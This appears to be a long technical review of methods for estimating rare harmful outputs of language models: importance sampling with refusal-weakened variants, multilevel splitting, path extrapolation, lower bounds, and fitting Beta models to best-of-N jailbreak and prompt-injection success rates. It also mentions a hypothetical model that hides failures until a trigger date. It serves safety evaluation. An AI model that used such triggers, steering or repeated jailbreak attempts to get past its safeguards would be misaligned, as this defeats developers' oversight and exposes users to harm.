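ARC argues for activation extrapolation by pointing to failures that no search could find. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. No known method can find an input that gives a chosen hash in any practical amount of time, so an importance sampler would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. But it is easy to estimate the probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

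A model could hide its failures in a similar way. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its natural failure rate today would be zero, so measuring that rate would not reveal the later failures. ARC suggests testing for such models with an input distribution wide enough to give every possible future input at least a tiny probability. Any estimate above zero would be a reason to investigate, but it would not be a natural failure rate, because the distribution would no longer represent ordinary use.

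ARC also wants to reduce these probabilities, and argues that minimising an estimate of them generalises adversarial training. If an estimate varies smoothly with the model's weights, developers can lower it by gradient descent, as in ordinary training. An importance-sampling estimate is a weighted sum over the failing inputs that the search found, so lowering it means training the model to behave differently on those inputs. Adversarial training does essentially the same thing, since a red team finds failures and the developer trains on them. If the search finds no failures, the developer has no inputs to train on, but an activation-based estimate can still be above zero, so training could still lower it.

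The argument needs an estimator that stays accurate while the model is trained to lower its estimate. QLD assumes that a and b are independent, so training could lower QLD's estimate by changing how a and b depend on each other, without making the model safer. Latent adversarial training, a related technique, also doesn't need inputs that make the model fail. It looks for small changes to the activations that cause bad outputs and trains the model to withstand them. ARC describes this as roughly equivalent to assuming that the activations follow their observed distribution plus normally distributed noise.

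### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting, a technique from the 1950s, estimates a rare probability as a product of larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. One of their problems was to find the probability that a small random change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. They gave each altered image a score s, the lead of the best wrong label over the right one, so that the classifier fails when s reaches 0. They then set a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, and used the identity

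P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last threshold before 0)

The program starts with a batch of random images and sets the first threshold so that a fixed share of them pass it. It discards the rest, copies the survivors until the batch is full again, and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the threshold. It then sets the next threshold and repeats the process. If half of the batch survives each round, the product of the surviving shares is about one in a billion after 30 rounds. If the classifier never fails, the thresholds never reach 0, so Webb and colleagues stop once this product falls below a chosen minimum and report a failure probability of zero.

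The method requires a measure of how close an input is to causing a failure. For a single target token, the gap between its score and the highest token score is enough. Another problem with text is that a program can't change a word slightly, the way it can slightly brighten a pixel.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this problem by splitting in activation space. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), collects the final-layer activations for 65,536 random inputs, rescales them much as QLD does, and assumes that each coordinate follows a Student-t distribution, which makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does. It then moves a batch of 2,000 activations through rising thresholds on the target's score. At each threshold, every activation takes 900 random steps, guided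 towards values that are likely under the fitted distribution. The estimate is the product of the fractions of activations that pass each threshold. It is a probability under the fitted distribution, so its accuracy depends on the fit, and some of the activations that produce the target may not correspond to any possible input.

Parulekar and Liu also criticise the scoring of the earlier experiment. The constants a, b and c come from a fit to the true rates, which an evaluator in a real deployment would not have. They score the raw estimates instead, with a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true rate r and an estimate e, it is

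∫ (t − r) ÷ (t + ε)^α dt, taken from r to e

multiplied by r^(α − 2) so that rare and less rare tokens count about equally. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. At α = 1.5, over- and underestimates by the same factor cost about the same. At α = 2, underestimates cost more, and without ε the formula is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. The table gives the average losses over the eight distributions of Wu and Hilton.

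| Scoring | Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly symmetric (α = 1.5) | 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| | 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The input searches ranked first in 2024 but now rank last, because they return zero for many of the rarest tokens and no fit corrects those zeros. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved its results, and the penalty for a zero depends on their choice of ε. Their version is still closer to an evaluator's real situation, because an estimate of zero doesn't show how small the rate is unless someone already knows roughly what it should be.

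QLD tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens, so it does better than GA-AMLS when underestimates are worse than overestimates. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are far too low, and how low depends on the assumed distribution. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model, 8% of its estimates were at least a thousand times too small with a Student-t distribution, compared with 92% with a normal distribution. A normal distribution also made extreme events look too rare in the driving studies.

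The comparison is also less reliable because the true rates were themselves estimated by sampling. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model under symmetric scoring. Its advantage was largest for the rarest tokens. Among tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times (rates above about one in 2 million), QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models.

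GA-AMLS is also slow, taking 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target token and three to seven times as long as the input searches. Parulekar and Liu's operation counts for the two-layer model suggest that one estimate takes over 100 times as much arithmetic as an ITGIS estimate. If ITGIS uses about 65,000 runs, the arithmetic for one GA-AMLS estimate would be enough to draw several million naive samples. Those samples would contain a one-in-a-million token several times and could be reused for every other target token. GA-AMLS therefore makes most sense for rates well below one in a million.

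### Calculating without samples

ARC's later work tries to avoid sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks where every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. The method starts from a formula for the input distribution and calculates, layer by layer, how the network's weights transform it. An exact calculation is usually intractable, so the method summarizes each layer's activations by their averages, their covariances and some higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution.

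In one experiment, they estimated how often an output of a network with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, would exceed a threshold. The calculation took about as much compute as running 5,695 samples, too few for naive sampling to measure anything much rarer than one in 5,695. For probabilities 100 times lower, about one in 570,000, the calculation's relative error was under 30%. It still beat sampling and three other baselines down to nearly one in 57 million.

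Wu and colleagues also used such an estimate for training, as the adversarial-training argument proposes. They trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide without showing it any examples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They hope this method could teach a network to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in its training data, which ordinary training can't do.

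All the networks that Wu and colleagues analysed for rare events had random weights and received normally distributed noise as input. The accuracy guarantees don't extend to trained networks, whose weights have structure that the calculation ignores. Wu and colleagues also list as an open problem the case where an evaluator has only samples of the inputs and no formula for their distribution, which is true of a chatbot's ordinary traffic.

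### From tokens to conversations

None of these experiments measured a harmful behaviour. ARC acknowledges that a developer worried about one token could block it with a filter. The failures that matter usually involve a whole answer or a series of actions, and the model's activations just before its first word don't determine everything it will write. The elicitation probability of a real message can also be anywhere between 0 and 1, so an estimator has to account for randomness in the model's answers as well as in the inputs.

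ARC proposes a way to express a complex failure as a single token. To define "the model writes buggy code", for example, an evaluator could show the code to a second model, ask whether it contains bugs, and count a final "YES" as the failure. None of these studies tested this. Gradients would be hard to use, since they don't pass through the random choice of each word, and the estimate would include the second model's mistakes.

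Inputs are a smaller obstacle for some methods than for others. ITGIS requires independent tokens by definition, and MHIS relies on them for efficiency. ARC suggests replacing the artificial distributions with the output of a language model, but the estimated rate would then apply to that model's imitation of users. GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS need only samples from q(x), so in principle a developer could run them on logged conversations without knowing how probable each conversation was. Parulekar and Liu, whose largest model has four layers, caution that nobody has tested whether their results hold for natural prompts or for models of modern size.

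## Estimating rare harmful answers with a less safe version of the model

The single-token experiments did not account for the randomness of a chatbot's answers, which means that even a familiar question can, on rare occasions, get a harmful answer. To estimate the probability of this for one question, called its elicitation probability, an evaluator can hold the question fixed and apply importance sampling to the answers. The evaluator samples from a less safe version of the same model, which serves as the proposal distribution and often gives the harmful answers that the original almost never gives.

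Importance weights are much easier to calculate for answers than for red-team prompts. A language model computes a probability for each token it writes, so an evaluator who can run both versions knows how likely each was to write a given answer y:

w(y) = P(original writes y) ÷ P(variant writes y)

As with red-team inputs, the evaluator adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of samples. Suppose the variant writes 1,000 answers, half of them harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write each harmful one. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001, and the estimate for the original model is 500 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or one harmful answer per 20,000 answers on average.

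### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much testing one answer per request can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small open models and scored the answers with the benchmark's own judge model. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

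| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking also depended on how many answers the researchers drew per request. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when they drew few, but less safe after about 1,000.

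Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one answer as harmful for 63% of the requests, even if the model always refused. The result for Olmo suggests that this judge errs less often. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. Its error rate may differ for other models.

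### Choosing the variant

The variant in this study is the original model with its internal activations shifted so that it refuses less often. The evaluator can set the strength of the shift. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers, but they are less like those the original would give, so the weights on the answers become more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore use two adjustments that bring the variant closer to the original.

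One is to mix the two models' probabilities for each next token:

(1 − α) × variant + α × original

Each token's mixed probability is at least α times the original model's probability, so no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. This limit compounds over longer answers, so with α at 0.5, ten tokens could still raise the weight about a thousandfold.

The other adjustment is to let the variant write only the first few tokens and have the original finish the answer. After the switch, both probabilities are the same, so the remaining ratios are exactly 1, as they were at most moments of the altered traffic in the driving studies. The first few words often determine whether a model complies. In examples from Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B begins a refusal to help with forged identity papers with "I can't provide" and a harmful answer to the same request with "I can provide".

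The ideal proposal would write only harmful answers, each in proportion to its probability under the original. Every answer would then have the same weight, and one sample would give the exact rate. No one can sample from this distribution efficiently, so the researchers search a grid of steering strengths, mixing shares and switching points for the setting that comes closest. They draw answers from randomly chosen settings and then pick the setting that maximises

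Σ w(yᵢ) · log P(setting writes yᵢ), summed over the harmful answers

where w(yᵢ) is now the answer's probability under the original divided by its probability under the random settings. This is the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for rare events. A setting scores well if it is likely to write the harmful answers that the original is most likely to write. Scoring another setting takes one pass over the stored answers and no new sampling. Angell and colleagues made the choice with 10% of the requests and then used a single setting per model for all of them.

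### The check against 10,000 answers

For each request, the researchers used 1,000 answers from the variant to estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers, then compared the estimate with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 from the original. Most estimates closely matched that share. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than naive sampling for the same accuracy, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

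The comparison leaves out every request whose 10,000 answers contained no failure, which removes 82% of the requests for Olmo. This also biases the measured rates of the remaining requests upward. A request with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 answers, and if it does, its measured rate is at least one in 10,000. The check is therefore informative only for rates of about one in 10,000 and above. It also doesn't test the judge, because the same judge scored both sets of answers.

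A smaller experiment tested failures closer to those in ordinary use. It used 20 harmless but leading questions for each of two behaviours, flattering the user's opinion and making up facts. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. On two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer behaviour. Angell and colleagues chose leading questions because typical harmless prompts produce these failures too rarely to check by brute-force sampling.

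### Different wordings of the same request

Being able to estimate elicitation probabilities with less compute let the researchers test how much those probabilities depend on wording. They asked xAI's Grok-3 to write 25 plain paraphrases of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests, which left 309. The researchers then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version.

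The paraphrases often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ probability of answering one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The estimate was 19%, about 200,000 times higher, when the request asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently". The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues also checked the worst paraphrases by naive sampling, drawing 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst paraphrase.

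The natural failure rate averages over all the ways users phrase a question, so the most dangerous phrasing can account for most of it. If each of those 25 paraphrases were equally common, Phi-4's average probability of a harmful answer would be at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the probability for the original wording. A benchmark with only one wording of each request can miss nearly all of this risk.

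The lowest estimates need more caution. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5.0 × 10⁻¹², or about one failure in 200 billion answers. A sample of 10,000 answers with no failures shows only that the rate is probably below 0.03%, which is 60 million times higher. The true rate may be as low as the estimate, or Phi-4 may fail once in 100,000 answers in some way that the less safe version never produced. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, but the estimate for one paraphrase of it was 14%.

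Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among a given number of queries. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluated queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the evaluated queries exceed the threshold τ, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to the evaluation set and used the rest to represent deployment. The forecasts matched the results on the deployment set well at several thresholds.

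This was a fairly easy test. A random split puts paraphrases of almost every request in both the evaluation and deployment sets, so the deployment queries only reworded familiar subjects. The researchers also scored the forecasts against importance-sampling estimates, which would share any systematic error with them. The formula can't forecast a risk above the highest one in the evaluation set; doing so would require extreme value theory.

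### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Importance sampling takes all its answers from one proposal. Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, proposed a method in May 2026 that uses a series of models between the safe and the unsafe one. They call it Logit Path Extrapolation, after the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. They tested it on Qwen 3 4B and a version of that model with its refusals removed. At each token, they combine the two models' scores:

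score(α) = α × original + (1 − α) × variant

The combined model is the variant at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. When the combined model complied less than half the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. The evaluator can therefore measure compliance at values of α where it is common and extend the line to α = 1.

In their procedure, the evaluator starts at α = 0.95 and moves down in steps of 0.05, with 10 answers at each step, until at least half comply. The evaluator then moves back up with 13 to 100 answers per step, stops at the first step with no compliance, and fits the line. Suppose compliance is 30% at α = 0.6 and 3% at α = 0.7. That is a tenfold drop for a 0.1 increase in α, so extending the line to the original model, at α = 1, gives a rate of 3 in 100,000. The estimate is sensitive to the slope. If the logarithm of the compliance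 rate fell 10% more slowly, the true rate would be about 2.5 times higher.

The main result is that the method needs up to 30 times fewer answers than naive sampling to sort prompts by whether the model ever complies. Pernice and Aranguri took the requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, that Qwen complied with in none of 100 answers. They divided these into requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 answers and requests it never complied with. They then measured how often a method gave a higher estimate to a request from the first group than to one from the second. A method could do this perfectly even if every rate it estimated were a thousand times too high. Pernice and Aranguri plot some predictions next to the measured rates but report no overall error for the estimated rates.

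The method also beat importance sampling on this test. However, the importance sampler in the test drew complete answers from the version without refusals and used none of the mixing, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even. The result therefore doesn't show which method is better when both are set up well.

Pernice and Aranguri present the straight line as an observation that may not hold in other settings. A simplified case in which the whole answer depends on one choice between complying and refusing helps explain the line. The log-odds of compliance, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), would then be exactly linear in α, and for small p the log-odds are almost the same as log p.

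Real models can fail in more than one way, and then the rates no longer follow the straight line. Suppose the model in the example above also has a second kind of failure, which occurs in 0.1% of answers at every α. At α = 0.7, this kind accounts for only a small part of the 3%, so the evaluator wouldn't notice it. At α = 1, it makes the true rate more than 30 times the predicted one. Extrapolation is therefore likely to underestimate the rate when the original model has failures that the variant does not make more common. The stopping rule tends to raise the estimate, because the last points in the fit are ones where at least one answer happened to comply.

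A useful feature of this method is that it works with any pass-or-fail result. Pernice and Aranguri suggest running a whole red-teaming program against each combined model, including conversations of several turns, and extrapolating how often it succeeds, but they haven't tested this. The result would estimate how often attacks succeed when success is rare. To estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, the evaluator would need to replace the attacks with ordinary conversations.

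### A lower bound on the failure rate

In its June 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, the non-profit research lab Transluce developed a more cautious way to use a second model. The report's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes the PRopensity BOund (PRBO) as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a criterion written in plain language. Transluce needed PRBO to train agents that write realistic prompts for finding rare behaviours, because an agent learns from rewards, and every prompt earns zero if the target model never shows the behaviour. Schwettmann (2025) explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that sampling from a separate proposal model gives the agent a smoother reward.

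A version for yes-or-no behaviours appears in a later Transluce study. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, credit it to the 2025 report. For a fixed prompt with elicitation probability p,

log p ≥ log(share of the variant's answers that fail) + average of log w(y) over those failures

The right-hand side resembles an importance-sampling estimate but uses the geometric mean of the weights instead of the ordinary mean. Suppose half of the variant's answers fail, and half of those failures have a weight of 0.1 and the rest a weight of 0.00001. The ordinary mean is about 0.05, so importance sampling gives a rate of 2.5%. The geometric mean is 0.001, so the bound is 0.05%. A few large weights affect the bound much less than they affect the importance-sampling estimate, so the bound is more stable, but it can be far below the true rate. It equals the true rate only if the variant's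 failures have the same distribution as the original's. With few samples, the calculated bound can exceed the true rate by chance.

A high lower bound is useful evidence that a prompt is dangerous, but a low one doesn't show that the prompt is safe, because the less safe variant may have produced failures that the original would hardly ever produce. An evaluator who wants to show that a failure is rare needs an upper bound, such as the one given by the rule of three.

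### Do the two models fail in the same way?

All of these methods work best when the variant's failures resemble the original model's. When they don't, importance sampling has the same coverage problem that it has with red-team inputs, because the sample will usually miss failures that the variant rarely produces.

Xun and colleagues tested this directly by collecting enough real failures to compare. They took 20 prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT and drew 50 million short answers to each from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for a total of one billion answers. A program searched the answers for seven text patterns that stand in for unwanted behaviour, such as swearing, Chinese characters, mentions of goblins, and a word repeated three times. The benchmark uses 21 combinations of prompt and pattern, whose rates range from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

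They measure how much the two sets of failures differ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely one model is than the other to write a given failure. They average over the original's failures to detect kinds that the variant misses, and over the variant's to detect unrealistic ones. Both averages are zero for a perfect match. A variant qualifies only if it shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers.

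No method gave accurate results with little compute. Changing the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) or steering the activations needed little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning the model on its own real failures gave better results after about a million runs and kept improving. None of the five more elaborate training methods from earlier research was more efficient than this simple fine-tuning, except that one had a slightly lower (better) score on one measure at its largest budget, by less than one standard error.

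Simple fine-tuning is of little use for estimating a rate, because collecting the training data already yields enough real failures to estimate the rate more accurately by counting them. At a budget of about 4 million runs, the median training set held 1,221 real failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 3%. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, the roughly 3 million samples drawn to build the training set would contain about 30 failures, which gives a standard error of 18%. The importance-sampling estimates from the fine-tuned models, based on 960 answers each, were typically off by a factor of about four. The two best prompting methods were off by a factor of roughly 20 to 90.

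Most of the errors were underestimates. A rule from probability theory explains why. The number of answers an accurate estimate needs is about

e^(KL over the original's failures) ÷ (share of the variant's answers that fail)

and with fewer answers, the estimate will probably be too low. Among variants that needed fewer than 960 answers by this rule, the median estimate was only 7% below the true rate. The others mostly gave estimates that were too low, and the error grew with the number of answers they needed. This is a reason to distrust estimates like the 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, which came from about 500 answers.

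A steered model can even do worse than naive sampling. When asked for a review of *The Old Man and the Sea*, Qwen used an em dash in 2.5% of its answers, and the steered variant did so in 19%. But the variant's KL over the original's failures was 10.3, so the rule requires about 156,000 answers from it. A thousand answers from the original model would include about 25 with an em dash.

Whether steering worked depended on the behaviour but had little to do with how rare it was. On the 108 combinations with enough data, steering always reached the 10% threshold for em dashes, swearing, repeated words and Chinese characters, and never reached it for goblins, mentions of ChatGPT, or sentences of the form "it's not X, it's Y". Both groups included rates from one in 100,000 to one in 100. Even when steering reached the threshold, the answers were not always realistic. When a user asked what "get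 sandbagged" means, the original model occasionally swore while explaining that it means being cheated, whereas the steered model produced gibberish with swear words in it.

These results don't contradict the agreement that Angell and colleagues found. Their main experiment weakened refusals, and the harmful answers of a model that refuses less may well resemble those the original gives when it fails to refuse. Angell and colleagues also used mixing and switching, which brought the variants closer to the original for every method Xun and colleagues tried them with. But many natural failures aren't failures to refuse, and the variant has to be less safe in the particular respect the evaluator wants to measure. A variant that refuses less would probably not misuse its search tool as a calculator any more often than GPT-5.1 did, so it would be a poor proposal for estimating how often that happens.

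An evaluator who can't sample a billion answers can still do some checks. If naive sampling finds several failures where importance sampling predicts almost none, the variant is missing some of the model's failures. Two variants made in different ways should also give similar estimates, though their agreement would not rule out a kind of failure that both miss. Reading the failures with the largest weights also helps, because they determine the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* says that the search for a good proposal may also uncover concrete ways the model can fail.

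### From one query to ordinary traffic

An evaluator with access to real conversations could apply these methods to a random sample of user messages. The variant would answer each message once, and the average of the weighted failures would estimate the natural failure rate. With a fixed budget, answering many messages once is usually better than answering fewer messages 500 times each, because new messages can reveal failures that more answers to the same message can't.

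The variant fails more often on dangerous messages, but those messages are still rare. In the earlier medicine example, naive sampling finds one failure per million messages. A variant that answered half of the medicine questions dangerously would raise that to one per 20,000, a 50-fold improvement. But only one message in 10,000 is a medicine question, so no variant could do better than one failure per 10,000 messages unless the evaluator also oversampled those questions.

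Schwettmann makes the same distinction about Transluce's agents: they can find situations that trigger a behaviour, but not how likely those situations are in real use. She suggests measuring behaviour on real user data where it is available and building realistic user simulators where it isn't. Angell and colleagues describe how a simulator could extend their method to whole conversations. The simulated user follows the same rule whichever model is answering, so the probabilities of the user's messages cancel and the conversation's weight is the product of the weights of the model's answers.

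Long conversations would make that product very uneven. Xun and colleagues saw the effect of length within single answers when they tested how often a model encouraged the user to commit suicide or claimed to have a physical body in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. These behaviours occurred at rates of 2.2 and 8.6 in 10,000, respectively, well above the rates for the benchmark's rarest tasks, yet every method did worse on them than on the main benchmark. One reason is that KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. Even a system prompt that explicitly demanded encouragement of suicide produced it in fewer than 10% of answers.

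## Inferring single-use failure from success after many attempts

Sampling from a less safe variant requires the model's token probabilities, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. They are more likely to have a published attack success rate, which often counts a query as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. An ordinary user sends a message once, so an evaluator would want to convert this rate into the single-attempt rate, the average chance that one attempt succeeds.

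### The simple inversion

If every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of succeeding, the ASR is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/N)

If attempts are independent and every query in the test is equally vulnerable, an attack success rate (ASR) of 78% within 1,000 attempts implies a single-attempt rate of 0.15%. But if the attack always succeeds on 78% of the queries and never succeeds on the other 22%, the single-attempt rate is 78%, the same as the ASR within 1,000 attempts.

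These two cases are the extremes. When vulnerability varies, many attempts go to queries that would have broken anyway, so the ASR is lower than it would be if every query had the average vulnerability. If attempts on a query are independent and equally likely to succeed, the simple inversion therefore gives a lower bound on the single-attempt rate, and the ASR gives an upper bound. An ASR of 78% within 1,000 attempts shows only that the single-attempt rate is between 0.15% and 78%.

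Tests that report results for several numbers of attempts allow a direct check of this inference. The figures below are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. They come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and a VentureBeat report on a test of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards.

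| Model | Measured single-attempt rate | ASR within N attempts | Simple inversion of that ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (N = 15) | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (N = 10) | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (N = 100) | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% (N = 200) | 0.8% |

The single-attempt success rate inferred from success after many attempts is too low in every case, by a factor of 23 for Opus 4.6. If an attacker learned from failed attempts, later attempts would succeed more often than the first, which would push the estimate up.

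### Letting vulnerability vary

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, drop the assumption of equal vulnerability. Their method, SABER (Scaling-Aware Best-of-N Estimation of Risk), treats each query's vulnerability p as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

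p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

and its average, which here is the single-attempt rate, is α ÷ (α + β). A smaller α puts more of the queries close to zero.

A query with vulnerability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. The share of queries still unbroken is the average of this over the Beta distribution:

1 − ASR = ∫ (1 − p)^N · p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) dp ÷ B(α, β), taken from 0 to 1

B(α, β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two powers of (1 − p) combine into one, so the integral has the same form as that constant, with β + N in place of β. Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, the result is

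1 − ASR = B(α, β + N) ÷ B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) ÷ Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N the last bracket is close to N^(−α), so

1 − ASR ≈ [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The share of queries still unbroken after N attempts falls as a power of N, even though each query's own chance of staying unbroken falls exponentially. This is because the remaining queries are mostly those with a vulnerability below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of such queries is roughly proportional to (1/N)^α.

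With α = 0.5 and β = 50, the single-attempt rate is 0.5 ÷ 50.5, or about 1%, but about a quarter of the queries have a vulnerability below 0.1%, while the most vulnerable tenth are above 2.7%. After 1,000 attempts on each query, 22% of the queries would remain unbroken under this Beta distribution, compared with about 4 in 100,000 if every query had a vulnerability of 1%.

| Attempts allowed | ASR | Simple inversion |
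|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 0.91% |
| 100 | 42% | 0.55% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 0.03% |

Every row uses the same model and queries, but the inversion's estimate is too low by a factor of more than six at 1,000 attempts and nearly 40 at 10,000.

### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

The idea that the ASR follows a predictable curve comes from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent 159 HarmBench requests over and over, with random superficial changes each time, until the model complied or reached a limit of 10,000 attempts for text. Across many models, the ASR roughly followed

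−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals the unbroken share, so this is the same power law with b in place of α. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final ASR with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio, but they consistently underestimated it for the models with the highest final ASRs.

The simple inversion works badly on the same data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Inverting the first figure gives a single-attempt rate of 0.53%, and inverting the second gives 0.015%. If the rate were 0.53% for every query, nearly all of them would have succeeded long before the 10,000th attempt.

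In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears at large N only if the density of vulnerabilities p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). The Beta distribution is one of several that meet this condition. They attribute Llama 3 8B's departure from the power law to its lack of very resistant queries, since attacks succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) then used a Beta model to predict success over many attempts from few samples, with extra sampling for the harder problems.

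SABER applies this approach to jailbreaks. Feng, Liu and colleagues used the same 159 requests and three methods of varying them, one that changes letters at random and two that use trained language models to write the variations. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini and scored the answers with two judges. For each of the 12 combinations of method, model and judge, they collected 10,000 attempts per request, enough to accurately measure the ASR within 1,000 attempts. Then, using only 100 attempts per request, they fitted α and β to the number of successes for each request and predicted the ASR within 1,000 attempts.

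Their main estimator starts from the ASR observed within n attempts and uses only the fitted α:

unbroken share at N = unbroken share at n × (n ÷ N)^α

When α is 0.37, for example, ten times as many attempts leave 43% as many requests unbroken. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points with 100 attempts per request, 2.3 points with 50, and 1.3 points with 200. A baseline that used each request's observed success rate as its true rate was off by 12.04 points, largely because it predicted that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never break.

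These averages include several combinations that were easy to predict because nearly every request broke. In the worst case, SABER predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%, so it overestimated the unbroken share by about 50%. Most of its errors were underestimates of the ASR. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations, and Feng, Liu and colleagues suggest that the others had too many requests that nearly always or almost never broke. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) had the same problem with a variant of the method, because a single Beta distribution couldn't represent both the requests that broke on nearly every attempt and the long tail that rarely broke.

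The fitted values also show that an attack with a higher ASR can have a lower single-attempt rate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, one of the trained models had a fitted single-attempt rate of about 27% and an ASR within 1,000 attempts of 75%. Random letter changes had a lower single-attempt rate, about 15%, but overtook the trained model at around 15 attempts and reached an ASR of 93%. Simple inversion gives single-attempt rates of 0.14% for the trained model and 0.26% for random letter changes, which are far too low and in the wrong order.

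### From polynomial to exponential growth

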